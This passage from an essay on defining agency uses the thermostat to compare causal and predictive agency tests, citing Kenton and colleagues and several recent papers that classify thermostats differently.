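*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its definition of agency on theirs, describes the thermostat as reactive and its model as implicit in its design. This fits the test well, because it was the designer who had to know that heaters warm rooms.

Including the designers makes the system an agent, but it doesn't make the setpoint its goal. The earlier question about the mouse's position also applies to room temperature. If people felt equally comfortable at every temperature, the designers probably wouldn't have adapted the thermostat to a reversed heater, since nobody would have bought it. Room temperature is then only a means to comfort or profit, just as the mouse's position was only a means. Neither version of the test identifies the 20 °C on the dial as a goal.

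The prediction test gives the same result for the accidental thermostat as for a manufactured one. The causal test gives different results once it includes how each came about, because the storm would have thrown the parts together in the same way whatever the heater did, while the designers would have built the thermostat differently if the heater had worked differently. That remains true after the designers die, so a manufactured thermostat in an empty house still counts as an agent.

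The causal test also depends on how the system is described. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that its result is relative to the choice of variables in the causal model, as Abel and colleagues note. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects more specifically that the test requires separating ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as the rule by which it decides. But one can write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the test finds an agent in only one version.

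Whether a thermostat is an agent can depend on what counts as part of its rule. Suppose an engineer adds a part that swaps the contacts whenever the room has moved away from the 20 to 22 °C range for three steps in a row. With the reversed heater, the room falls to 17 °C, the contacts swap, and the room recovers. If the position of the contacts is part of the thermostat's rule, the rule has adapted and the thermostat is an agent. But the thermostat is not an agent if the contacts are just a moving part, because it has then followed one fixed rule all along, "swap after three bad steps".

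According to Kenton and colleagues, a change to a mechanism lasts over many repetitions, so the system has time to adapt, whereas a change to an ordinary variable affects only one. This distinction helps with the mouse, which faces the same choice repeatedly. It helps less with a thermostat that runs continuously, because one has to decide how many steps make up a repetition. Swapping the contacts looks like a new rule if a repetition is one step, but it is an event within a single repetition if a repetition is a whole winter.

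### Opposite classifications

Recent papers classify the thermostat differently. In *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers*, Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues (2025) count it as a minimal observer. Their definition requires a system to have a boundary, to update an internal state from what it senses, and to act in a way that changes what it senses next. An electron fails because it has no internal mechanism for updating its state. They call the thermostat an observer, not an agent, so they don't directly contradict researchers who deny it agency. But an observer in this sense does much of what other researchers expect of a simple agent.

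*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) acknowledges that some approaches in AI treat thermostats as agents, but reserves the word "agency" for systems that use a model to deliberate. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* excludes the thermostat for a different reason. It requires an agent to weigh how much a situation matters, given what the agent already knows or is committed to, and says that merely comparing a temperature with a threshold doesn't do this.

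These papers disagree about which abilities a system needs to count as an agent. Their definitions are all compatible with the four-state cycle as an account of how a thermostat works, and with the same temperature predictions. Some of the papers have reasons for their choice of definition. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* is about theories of free will, which concern deliberation, and it allows that other fields may need other concepts of agency.

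*A Matter of Time* gives a more general reason for a strict definition. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells all show stable behaviour, and an observer can find a preferred state for each of them. If that were enough for agency, the word would no longer distinguish between things whose standards have different origins. This is a good reason for anyone who wants to make that distinction. An engineer simulating the heating of a large building may not need to, and can call every thermostat an agent without making the temperature predictions less accurate. A court deciding who should pay for a burst pipe needs a stricter definition, because it can order the manufacturer to pay but not the thermostat.
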